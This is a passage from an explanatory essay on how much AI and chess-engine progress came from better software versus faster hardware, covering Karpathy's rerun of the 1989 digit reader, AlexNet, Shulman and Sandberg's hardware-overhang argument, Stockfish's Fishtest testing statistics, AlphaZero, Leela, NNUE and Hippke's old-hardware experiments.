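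Much of the design came from reasoning about images. A stroke or corner detector that is useful in one part of an image is probably useful elsewhere, so the network applied the same small set of weights at every position, a method called convolution. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues explained in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* that a network with a separate weight for every connection would have had far too many parameters to work well on new digits.

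The same group trimmed the network to 2,578 weights, and a signal-processing board in a personal computer could then read more than ten digits a second. They also reported that backpropagation handled a large task far better than its results on smaller, artificial problems had suggested.

### What later methods could have done in 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to find out how much of the progress since then had come from better methods. The original images were lost, so he took the same number of digits from MNIST, a larger collection, and shrank them to the same size. Training had taken three days in 1989 and now took 90 seconds on a laptop. Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, without enlarging the network or using more images.

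| Change, added to those above it | Passes through the training images | Misread digits out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Network as in 1989 | 23 | 82 |
| A different measure of error, suited to choosing among ten categories | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of the correction for each weight | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted at random by up to one point | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, which switches off some units at random during training, and a simpler curve in each unit | 80 | 32 |

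Together these changes removed about 60 percent of the errors without increasing the computation the finished network needed to read a digit. Karpathy also enlarged the training set to 50,000 images, which cut the errors to 54 with the 1989 methods and to 24 with the modern ones.

A researcher in 1989 could have tested all of these methods. At three days for 23 passes, the five runs in the table would have taken about 27 days on the original workstation. Even with ten failed runs for every successful one, the work would have taken less than a year, or a few months on several workstations. The random shifts in particular needed no advanced theory. On this small task, then, a lack of ideas delayed a good part of the later progress.

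But a researcher in 1989 would have struggled to recognise some of the improvements. With 82 errors, the chance variation is about nine either way, so a single run could not have shown that AdamW helped or that the new measure of error did no harm. Of the individual steps, only the random shifts made a difference clearly larger than chance. Karpathy also knew in advance which methods to try, because others had spent three decades testing them on larger networks.

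Several important later inventions would not have improved the 1989 digit reader. Karpathy left out residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, and batch normalisation, which keeps the signals between layers in a steady range, because they matter only in much larger networks. A small version of the Transformer adapted for images did no better than the old design. Someone who thought of these methods in 1989 and tried them on the digit reader would have had good reason to drop them. Karpathy concluded that even with knowledge from the future, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

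### Old methods on graphics cards

In the years after 1989, many researchers moved away from plain neural networks. On MNIST, more complicated methods kept beating them, and networks with many layers seemed to work no better than shallow ones. A mathematical explanation was that backpropagation's corrections can shrink exponentially as they pass back through the layers, so the earliest layers barely learn.

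Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, asked whether deep networks really failed or just needed more training than anyone had given them. They trained five networks without convolution on MNIST's 60,000 images, using a graphics card, a chip made for video games that does many simple calculations at once. The card ran backpropagation forty times as fast as an ordinary processor. Their best network, with six layers and 12 million weights, misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method.

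Misreading four fewer digits could be luck, but the experiment showed that the old method could match the complicated new ones. The best network took 114.5 hours to train. An ordinary processor of 2010 would have needed about six months. By the paper's estimate, processors in the 1990s were at least twenty times slower still, so the same run would have taken ten years or more. Researchers had largely given up on large plain networks without being able to test one properly, the problem Moravec had complained about in 1976.

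Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. But their result depended on one newer idea, which was to slightly rotate, stretch and warp all the training images before every pass, so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. The warping method dates from 2003, and they chose its settings by experimenting with small networks. Without these distortions, a network with 12 million weights could have memorised the 60,000 training images.

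AlexNet brought neural networks back to the centre of AI two years later. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and AlexNet missed the right answer for 15.3 percent of them, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

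AlexNet used convolution and backpropagation, like the 1989 digit reader, but it was much larger, with 60 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. Its creators added random changes to the images, dropout, and the simpler curve that Karpathy later tried on the digit reader. They had first tested the curve on a smaller network, which then learned six times as fast, so a small trial was enough to find one of these additions. The curve alone made no substantial difference on the digit reader.

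Krizhevsky trained the network on two gaming graphics cards for five to six days. If the cards ran at about a third of their peak speed, the training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At the speed of the 1989 training run, the Bell Labs workstation would have needed more than 60,000 years to do the same amount of computation. A Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of 1989, would have needed about six years even at its peak speed, and nobody had yet collected a million labelled photographs.

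People on both sides of the wider debate can therefore cite AlexNet. It did not need a large laboratory's computers, as Sutskever pointed out in 2025. But its two cheap graphics cards did millions of times more computation than the researchers of 1989 had used, which was possible only because the games industry had paid to develop such cards.

### Shulman and Sandberg on late software

In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* examined what would follow if AI were limited by software. It began with an argument they found in Moravec and others. Cheap computers would exceed the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and people would probably develop software for human-level AI within two decades after that, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities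 are softer* (2010), adds a third premise, that human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

Shulman and Sandberg thought the first premise was quite plausible, given the semiconductor industry's plans. They thought the third was moderately plausible, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it at high speed, and evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. Critics usually attacked the second premise, since people could have powerful hardware without knowing how to program it.

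They found mixed evidence for the second premise. Better hardware had clearly helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, and it had let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms automatically. But in many fields the link between hardware and progress was weak, and better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically.

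Moravec could have replied that AI programs had received almost none of that growth before 1990. The comparison also measures hardware and ability on different scales. A billionfold increase in computing is only about thirty doublings, and if each doubling adds a fixed amount of ability, as it roughly did in chess for a while, the increase would not make AI a billion times better. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) later compared the two sources of progress directly and found that better algorithms had contributed from half as much to about as much as better hardware.

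Shulman and Sandberg suggested that AI research has a serial bottleneck, in which some steps have to wait for earlier ones. They thought that 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten, because important ideas are rare and researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can plan the next. Some of Karpathy's changes depended on earlier results in this way, since he chose the random shifts after seeing that the network had memorised its training images. A workstation five times faster could have run such a sequence much sooner, but five workstations of the original speed could not. Faster hardware therefore relieves part of the bottleneck, but it does not shorten the time people need to think of the next experiment.

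If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while researchers search for the right program. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives twenty years after the hardware was good enough. By then, running one copy would cost about a thousandth as much, so the developers could immediately run a thousand copies, or a faster or larger version. This is the hardware overhang that Hippke later looked for in chess. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, so they could add copies only as fast as they could get more hardware.

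Shulman and Sandberg concluded that AI would probably bring either an early, gradual change or a late, sudden one. They considered a sudden change more dangerous because it would leave little time to make the systems safe. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing hardware growth, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

This argument works best for a handwritten program. Training a learning system can take far more compute than running it, so an overhang can appear even when hardware is the bottleneck. Llama 3.1-405B fits into the memory of about a dozen chips, and the 16,000 chips that trained it could run about a thousand copies as soon as training ended. An early arrival of human-level AI might therefore be less gradual than Shulman and Sandberg expected.

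### Sutton's and Hooker's readings

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation, mainly search and learning, are the most effective in the end. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first, but the improvement levelled off, and programs with less built-in knowledge and more computing power overtook theirs.

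The digit reader and AlexNet fit this pattern fairly well. Both learned their detectors from examples, and the knowledge their designers built in, mostly convolution, was limited enough to stay useful as the networks grew. Sutton's lesson is about which methods succeed, not how much computing people need to discover them. But it suggests that small experiments are biased toward methods full of human knowledge. Such methods tend to look better while computers are slow, so researchers who compare one with a general method on a small machine may choose the wrong one.

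Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, put more weight on luck. Her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Ordinary processors held neural networks back for decades because they handled the networks' many parallel calculations inefficiently. Hooker cites a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores for it in 2012, and a year later another group did the same work with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

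If Hooker is right, better algorithms than today's may already exist in old papers but look bad because they run slowly on graphics cards. That would support people who expect a small group to find a much more efficient route to general AI. But the group would still have to recognise the right algorithm. Most researchers were not convinced by backpropagation until it could run on a different kind of chip, even though anyone could check its efficiency on paper.

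## How the strongest chess engines were found, 2005 to 2026

By 2005, one home computer could play nearly 3,000 games a day between two versions of a chess program, with about ten seconds per side for each game. That was enough to detect a large improvement, but detecting small ones takes far more games. Since 2013, volunteers have lent Stockfish's developers their computers to run these games.

### Programmers working alone

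Several of the best engines of the 2000s were each largely the work of one person. Tord Romstad released Glaurung in 2004, Fabien Letouzey published the code of Fruit 2.1 in June 2005, and Vasik Rajlich's Rybka led the rating lists from the end of that year. In 2008 Marco Costalba started a new version of Glaurung and named it Stockfish.

Engines of this generation relied on search methods that a programmer could think of at a desk. One is null-move pruning, which Chrilly Donninger popularised in 1993. The program lets one side skip its turn and then searches to a reduced depth. If that side's position is still too good for the opponent to have allowed, a real move would almost certainly be even better, so the program drops the line. Another is late move reductions, which Romstad helped to popularise. The program sorts the moves by how promising they look and searches the later ones less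 deeply. If one of these does better than expected, the program searches it again to full depth.

Slate and Atkin had abandoned selective search in 1973. These methods made engines selective again, but more safely, because the program neglects a line only after a short search suggests it doesn't matter.

Programmers could explain by reasoning why the methods should work, but they had to play games to find out how much search depth to take away and from which moves. The number of games they needed depended on the size of the gain.

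### Why small gains need many games

A gain of 2 Elo points raises a program's expected score against its old version from 0.5 to about 0.503. The results of single games scatter around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.4 if a little over a third of them are draws. The average of *n* games has a standard deviation of 0.4/√n. To tell the gain from zero at the usual 95 percent level, it must be 1.96 times as large as that, so

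n = (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.00288)² ≈ 74,000 games.

If half the games are draws, the number of games needed falls to about 60,000. Even with 74,000 games, a true two-point gain has only an even chance of passing, because the measured gain is too low half the time. The programmer needs about 150,000 games for an 80 percent chance.

| Gain in Elo points | Expected score | Games needed | Time on one processor core, at half a minute a game |
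|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 297,000 | 103 days |
| 2 | 0.503 | 74,000 | 26 days |
| 10 | 0.514 | 3,000 | 1 day |
| 30 | 0.543 | 330 | 3 hours |
| 130 | 0.679 | 19 | 10 minutes |

A lone programmer could therefore find a 30-point improvement in an evening. But once the large gains have been found, an engine improves mostly through changes worth a point or two, and testing each of those would take one core a month or more. Most changes fail, and the programmer has to play the games to learn that too.

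Each game takes little computation, however, and no game depends on the result of another. A thousand cores can play 74,000 short games in under 40 minutes. The work therefore suits many ordinary computers with no fast connection between them.

### Fishtest

At first Costalba tested changes to Stockfish by himself, and testing slowed development. In early 2013 Gary Linscott wrote Fishtest, a system that distributes the test games over the internet. Linscott reported in the forum thread *Beta for Stockfish distributed testing* that up to six computers had played over 400,000 games during the trial phase. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Fishtest had 2,226 testers and 363 developers by July 2024.

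According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, volunteers' computers test the changes that developers submit. Each computer downloads the code of the current Stockfish and the changed version, compiles both, plays a batch of games between them and uploads the results. Every change that affects the search has to pass this test.

Fishtest uses a sequential test, so the number of games isn't fixed in advance. The test compares the hypothesis that a change gains nothing with the hypothesis that it gains a certain amount. As results come in, the server calculates how much more probable they are under the second hypothesis than under the first. If the developers accept a 5 percent risk of error in each direction, the test ends when the results are about 19 times more probable under one hypothesis than under the other.

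Suppose the two hypotheses are that a change gains zero points and that it gains two. A fixed-length test with the same error rates as the sequential test would need about 209,000 games. The sequential test takes about 100,000 on average if the change gains exactly zero or two points, and only about 10,000 if it makes the engine ten points weaker. Bad ideas are common, so rejecting them early saves a great deal of computing.

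A change that passes in short games has to pass again in longer ones. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, four short games take about two minutes on one core, and four long ones take about twelve. The second stage checks that the change also helps when the engine searches more deeply. It also makes a worthless change less likely to pass by luck. If each stage lets through one worthless change in twenty, both together let through one in 400. Developers could still get a worthless idea accepted by submitting many variants of it, so the same page advises them to stop after four or five tries.

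The project also looks for ways to get more information from each game. Games from evenly balanced openings often end in draws, which reveal little about which version is stronger, and the developers found that unbalanced openings work better. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* sets the limits of a test in "normalized Elo", a measure that accounts for the scatter of the results. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the normalized Elo.

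Fishtest can detect changes too small for a strong player watching the games to notice. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, making the program 1 percent faster adds about 2.1 points in short games, and a speedup of 0.24 percent has an even chance of passing the first stage.

In Fishtest's first twelve months, Stockfish gained 120 points and rose to the top of the major rating lists. *Stockfish Progression*, an early account, reports over 15,000 tests and 600 years of processor time, or about 350 core-hours per test. By November 2026, the volunteers' computers had played over 10.3 billion games, using more than 20,900 years of processor time, or just over a minute per game. A home computer with eight cores would have needed about 2,600 years to play them.

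This is still far less computing than it takes to train a large language model. If a core does between ten and a hundred billion operations a second, all the games on Fishtest took between 7 × 10²¹ and 7 × 10²² operations. Meta used at least 500 times as many to train Llama 3.1-405B. But Fishtest has used far more computing than the finished engine needs to play well, since Stockfish beats any human even on old or low-end machines.

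### AlphaZero

In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented a program that had learned chess without human games or handwritten evaluation. David Silver and colleagues described it fully in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018).

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. A search uses the probabilities to decide which lines to explore and the estimates to evaluate the positions they reach. At first the network's outputs are random, and the program plays badly against itself. But the search looks ahead, so its moves are usually somewhat better than the network's own. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. The improved network then makes the search better, which produces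 better games for further training.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero for nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, to play 44 million training games. It used a few dozen newer TPUs to adjust the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours. One first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play the same games. At peak speed, the 5,000 chips could do about 1.5 × 10²² operations in nine hours, so this run may have used about as much computing as Fishtest has in its history.

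AlphaZero needed only one machine with four TPUs to play. It examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, but evaluated each one much better. In their first match of 100 games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

The nine hours don't include the work of finding the method. DeepMind had developed it over several years for Go, then used nearly the same settings for chess. Some of that work was experimental tuning. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (2018), Yutian Chen and colleagues reported that automatic tuning of AlphaGo's settings before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, raised its score against the untuned version from 50 to 66.5 percent, a gain of about 120 Elo points.

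Finding the central idea took much less computing. Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber at University College London published essentially the same training loop in May 2017, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They tested it on Hex, a simpler game, using a 9-by-9 board, and their program beat a former champion program. This is good evidence that a small group could find the idea and see its promise in a small trial. The trial could not show that the loop would beat the best chess engine. DeepMind needed thousands of chips to show that within a day.

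### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. In January 2018 Linscott and others announced Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project to repeat AlphaZero's success with volunteers' computers. These computers, most of which have graphics cards, play training games with the latest network and send the games to a server, which trains the next network on them.

Leela's developers took the main idea from DeepMind's published paper. In April 2018 Leela entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship and lost 25 of its 28 games. Late that year DeepMind published more details of its network and settings, and Leela's developers soon adopted them. In May 2019 Leela beat Stockfish 53.5 to 46.5 in the championship's final.

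The volunteers who trained Leela knew AlphaZero's method, but they still needed a lot of computing to generate training games. By June 2025 Leela had played over 2.5 billion games against itself, more than fifty times as many as AlphaZero. Some of these games were used to train networks stronger than DeepMind's, so the total doesn't show how many would have been needed just to reproduce AlphaZero.

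The stored games have reduced the computing needed for later experiments. Leela's developers now train most new networks on games from earlier runs, so they can try a new design without first playing millions of games with it. In 2022 they replaced the original type of network with a Transformer. The newer networks reportedly play at grandmaster level without search, evaluating only one position per move.

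Leela can therefore play very well with little compute during games, though its developers give it much more in competitions. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (Rebel, 2026) reports that the championship hardware was eight of the fastest gaming graphics cards for Leela and up to 512 processor threads for Stockfish.

Meanwhile, Stockfish's developers kept improving the handwritten approach through Fishtest. In January 2020 they announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. AlphaZero's score in that match corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, so two years of small, tested changes could bring a gain similar in size to the one from DeepMind's new method. This doesn't prove that Stockfish had overtaken AlphaZero, because versions of one engine tend to show larger rating differences against each other than against other opponents.

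### NNUE

Stockfish's next large gain came from shogi, or Japanese chess. In 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu invented NNUE, an "efficiently updatable" neural network that evaluates positions quickly on an ordinary processor.

Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, relative to the king's position. In the first version for Stockfish, each piece on the board contributed 256 numbers to a set of 256 running sums, with one set for each player's point of view. With 30 pieces besides the kings, calculating one set from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. An ordinary move only takes a piece off one square and puts it on another, so the program can subtract 256 old numbers and add 256 new ones, which takes 512 operations instead of 7,680. It has to recalculate a set from scratch only when that side's king moves. The remaining layers are small enough to recalculate every time.

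Arithmetic is enough to establish the saving, without an experiment. But it didn't settle whether the network would improve a chess engine, because the network was still slower than the handwritten evaluation and Stockfish would have to search fewer positions. Hisayori Noda, another shogi programmer, adapted NNUE for Stockfish, and volunteers trained early networks on their own computers. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was about 130 points stronger than version 11, according to Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. About twenty games are enough to detect a gain of that size, but the project used tests of 40,000 long games to measure its progress in August 2020, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020).

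Stockfish's handwritten evaluation took many years of programming and testing. Stockfish still used it for some positions until version 16.1, which removed it entirely.

NNUE's training has since grown far beyond what one volunteer could do from scratch. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, uses networks trained on over 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela. Stockfish 19, released in September, used hundreds of billions, all evaluated by a strong Leela network. Stockfish can run on a phone, but part of its strength comes from the billions of games that volunteers ran on their graphics cards for Leela.

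Training also hasn't replaced the match games. Developers upload each new network to Fishtest, where it goes through the same short and long tests as any other change. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44. If the average accepted change adds one or two points, each release required about 20 to 45 changes.

### How much of the progress came from testing

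Chess programmers disagree about how much of the progress to credit to software and how much to hardware. In 2025 Ronald de Man, who built the endgame tables that many engines use, argued in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* that progress in software had been spectacular. He pointed to a match in which a 2020 version of Stockfish, from before it used a neural network, beat Fruit 2.1 by a wide margin on the same hardware, even though Stockfish had a thousandth of the thinking time. De Man accepted that hardware had "enabled" this progress, through the internet and the ability to play many fast test games. Christopher Whittington, a veteran chess programmer, replied that most of the progress had been impossible before computers had enough speed and memory.

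Later in the same thread, John Kominek said he thought nobody could fully separate cause from effect. Stockfish's developers use "what is effectively a supercomputer cluster" to build a program for laptops and phones, and he doubted that today's Stockfish could exist if they had developed it using only phones.

People who credit individual programmers can point to null-move pruning, late move reductions and NNUE. They can also point to Giraffe, a chess engine that Matthew Lai wrote for a master's thesis in 2015. Its neural network learned to evaluate positions in three days on a single twenty-core computer, and it played at about the level of an International Master, one rank below grandmaster. Lai then joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero. A participant in the thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* judged that only Rybka, between its first and third versions, had improved as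 fast as Stockfish did under Fishtest. Rybka had no public testing network, though the participant also credited proper testing.

These examples show that one person with modest hardware could find some of the most valuable ideas. But an engine with only those ideas would be hundreds of Elo points weaker than today's Stockfish, which also includes improvements found through thousands of tests.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured how strongly Stockfish's progress depends on testing. They counted the number of tests completed on Fishtest each day as the research input. As the output they used the engine's efficiency, meaning how much less computing it needs to reach a given strength. They converted rating gains into efficiency on the assumption that twice the thinking time is worth about 99 points. They then fitted the formula

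growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ,

where A is efficiency, I is the number of tests per day and θ is a constant. The exponent λ says how much faster progress becomes with more tests, and β says how much harder it becomes as the engine improves.

The best fit gave λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so doubling the number of tests per day speeds up progress by about 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency slows later progress by about 28 percent. The ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. At that ratio, each doubling of testing would make the engine about 1.8 times as efficient in the long run.

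Dividing the yearly growth in efficiency (55 percent) by the yearly growth in tests (23 percent) gives a return of 2.4, almost three times the fuller estimate. This simpler method overstates the return because it attributes all progress to the growth in testing, but Stockfish would also have improved if the number of tests had stayed the same.

The data make it unlikely that testing had no effect (p = 0.004), but Erdil and colleagues call the evidence weaker than they would like. Volunteers may lend more computers when the engine is already improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. The sudden jump from NNUE also makes the series hard to model.

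The estimated return depends heavily on how many rating points a doubling of thinking time is worth. If a doubling were worth only 50 points, as it may be in slower games, the same rating gains would mean twice as many doublings of efficiency, and the estimated return would double to about 1.65.

The number of tests is also an imperfect measure of experiment compute. Small changes take more games to test than large ones, so the computing can grow while the number of tests stays the same. Programmers also have to think of each change before Fishtest can test it, and a day with twice as many tests is usually a day with more ideas. The estimate therefore can't separate the contribution of the volunteers' computers from that of the programmers.

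## New engines on old computers and old engines on new ones, 2020 to 2022

Many chess engines from the 1990s still run on modern computers, and anyone can slow a modern engine to the speed it would have had on an old one. Programmers can therefore test how much of the progress in chess came from better software and how much from faster hardware.

They had argued about this for years. In the 2008 forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, a programmer posting as Don bet that going back in a time machine with everything known by then would produce nothing better than what people could get "by waiting a couple of years for computers to double in speed". In the same thread, Uri Blass pointed to games played by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, in which Rybka 3 on one 1.2-gigahertz processor had drawn 20–20 with a rival that had four cores at twice the speed.

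In *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) reported a more lopsided match. Two strong players had claimed that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers had become faster. Silver put the new engine Komodo 8 on a smartphone and Deep Shredder 10, from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. Komodo won four games and drew two. The match had only six games because Silver had to enter every move by hand, and it covered only eight years of progress in software.

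### Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 1990s computer

Hippke's 2020 experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* went back much further. It used Stockfish 8, released in 2016, which still had a handwritten evaluation function. Hippke imitated old computers, instead of using real ones, by limiting the number of positions the engine could search. This works because a processor a hundred times slower searches a hundredth as many positions in the same time.

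Hippke ran 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself, and against older engines to calibrate the ratings. Hippke then used published benchmarks to match each number of positions to an approximate processor speed and a year when such processors were on sale.

Under tournament conditions, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at the speed of a 2019 computer and about 3,000 at the speed of a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a good home computer from 1997. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, at 68 MIPS, close to the speed of a 100-megahertz 486 processor, which was on sale from 1994 and ran at about 70 MIPS.

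Each doubling of speed added fewer points as computers got faster. Going from about 4 to 8 MIPS added about 300 points. Around the speed of the 486, a doubling added about 120, and at the top of the range only about 30. The new engines' advantage over engines of the time shrank on the slowest machines. Hippke's explanation is that no algorithm can do much with so little computing.

In 2021 Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the experiment with a method others could reproduce. Hippke started from Stockfish 8's rating of 3302 on CCRL, a list based on games between engines, which it had reached with about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played the engine against a copy with half as much time, then that copy against one with a quarter, and so on through twelve halvings. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335.

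This time Hippke concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, not 1994. Actual engines for home computers reached that level around 2006, so the hardware overhang lasted about ten years.

However, the benchmarks Hippke collected also fit an earlier date. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 searched 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8. In the 22.5 seconds per move that Hippke assumed, it would search about 140,000 positions, which corresponds to a rating of 2977 in the new results. World championship games allow several times as long per move. Hippke warned that for computers from before 2000, the speed matched to a given year could be off by a factor of a few, enough to move the date by several years. An ordinary computer from the mid-1990s could probably have played at about Kasparov's level, but the experiments can't determine the exact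 year.

Another reason for caution is that Hippke gave the engine a gigabyte of memory at every speed, while a typical 486 had at most a few tens of megabytes. The difference probably matters little, because the size of the table of stored positions seems to change Stockfish's rating by only a few points. An old processor also lacks some instructions that modern programs use, so programmers had to recompile Stockfish to run it on one. But Hippke thought a version written for old hardware might run a few times faster.

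The ratings are less certain, because games between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, but only 379 points ahead on the CCRL list. If Hippke's matches between fast and slow copies exaggerated the difference too, the slowed engine was stronger than estimated. Nobody tested it against a grandmaster, so the comparison with Kasparov also depends on how well ratings from games between engines match human ratings.

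### Neural engines on slow machines

Neural networks do worse on slow machines, according to Hippke's first experiment. Leela Chess Zero reached a rating of about 3,000 at the speed of a 200-megahertz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 needed about half as much computing to reach the same rating. Some old machines could not have held Leela's network in memory.

Programmers disagree about how much memory a neural engine needs. One participant in the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* (2020) suspected that a clever programmer could run something very like Stockfish's neural evaluation, NNUE, even on computers from the 1960s. Whittington argued in *The future of computer chess* that NNUE requires a lot of memory. Another programmer, Folkert van Heusden, replied sarcastically that he could "barely fit it in 320 kB ram". Home computers in the mid-1990s had many times that much memory,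 but a smaller network may play worse.

Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reports a test of a recent neural engine with enough memory but very little speed. The experimenter, who goes by EvilNalu, ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from 2010. Stockfish searched only 2,200 positions a second but still decisively beat a 2002 version of Fritz running on a modern desktop processor. EvilNalu took Fritz's rating to be 2,800 because that version had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik on a machine of about the same speed.

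EvilNalu then slowed the little computer further and gave its opponent, Stockfish 1.0, thirty times as much thinking time. This was equivalent to running Stockfish 17.1 at about 50 positions a second in a game of normal length. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 points out of 100, a rating of about 2,750. With twice as much time, or about 100 positions a second, it scored 59.5 points, a rating of about 2,900. The chance error in a match of this length is around 60 rating points either way.

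EvilNalu estimates that a 386, the processor generation before the 486, could run Stockfish 17.1 at about 350 positions a second. That would be fast enough for a rating above 3,000 if the network fitted into memory. Judged by processor speed alone, the overhang has therefore grown since Hippke's experiment.

### Better software, bigger computers and a better fit between them

Hippke's first experiment ran new software on old hardware, but not old software on new hardware. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, explained why both tests are needed in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to know how quickly AI might improve if people invested far more in software research. He divided the progress of chess engines into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

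The last factor exists because programmers design an engine for the computers they expect people to use. Some innovations, such as alpha-beta pruning, help far more on a fast machine than on a slow one. Similarly, the table of stored positions helps only if the computer has memory for it. Participants in *Hardware vs Software* argued over whether to credit this table to hardware or software, and one of them answered that it was neither, but "a synergistic effect."

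Christiano proposed two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own time, and the experimenter finds the least compute the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much better the new software is at the job the old engine was built for. In the second, the new engine runs on new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. This measures the same improvement plus the gain from adapting the software to bigger computers.

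Suppose the new engine can beat the old one with a hundredth of the old hardware, but the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete with the new one. Better software then accounts for a factor of 100 on old machines, and another factor of 100 that appears only on new machines. If the new software were 100 times more efficient at every scale, both matches would give 100.

Christiano also wanted to leave out knowledge that programmers had gained with large computers, such as learned evaluations and tables of solved endgames, if it would have cost too much to produce in the old engine's time. Counting such knowledge as better software would make human research look more productive than it was. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment.

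### An old engine on a new computer

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested the reverse using Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, whose author had since adapted it to work with modern testing software. In 1996 the Swedish list rated it 2415 on a 90-megahertz Pentium.

Rebel lost a thousand straight games to the latest Stockfish, so Hippke knew it was weaker but not by how much, since a player who never scores has no measurable rating. Hippke then rented a server and had Rebel play 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, with both engines on the same modern hardware. Rebel won none and drew 18, all with the white pieces. This put it 941 rating points behind, with a margin of error of 63. Since Stockfish 13 was rated about 3630 at that speed, Rebel's rating came to about 2689.

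Combined with the 2020 experiment, this gives a rating for each pairing of software and hardware.

| Engine | Computer of the mid-1990s | Computer of about 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish | about 2850 (version 8) | 3630 (version 13) |

The new engine on the new computer is 1,215 points stronger than the old engine on the old one. New software alone adds about 435 points and new hardware alone adds 274. The other 506 points, more than 40 percent of the total, appear only when the new software runs on the new hardware, which is the adaptation Christiano was asking about.

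The figure of 506 is rough because the Pentium in the top row was somewhat faster than the 486 in the bottom row, and the ratings come from different lists. The bottom row also compares two versions of Stockfish, and only the later one has a neural network. Using version 8's rating of about 3,400 instead of version 13's reduces the part that neither change explains alone to about 275 points, which is still as much as Rebel gained from a computer about 200 times faster.

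Hippke divided the progress differently, crediting 23 percent of the 1,215 points to hardware and 77 percent to software. This split counts all of the joint effect as software. One could equally measure the software gain on the old computer, which would credit software with about 36 percent and hardware with the rest.

The shares also depend on the period. Hippke compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021 and found that the older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Good home processors became only eight times faster in those years. An eightfold speedup closed 189 points of the gap, which is half of it by the CCRL ratings but only 30 percent by Stockfish's own tests.

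In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar experiment on real old hardware with SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true by setting each variable to true or false. The researchers tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, giving each 15 minutes per problem on each of two computers, one from 1999 and one from 2019.

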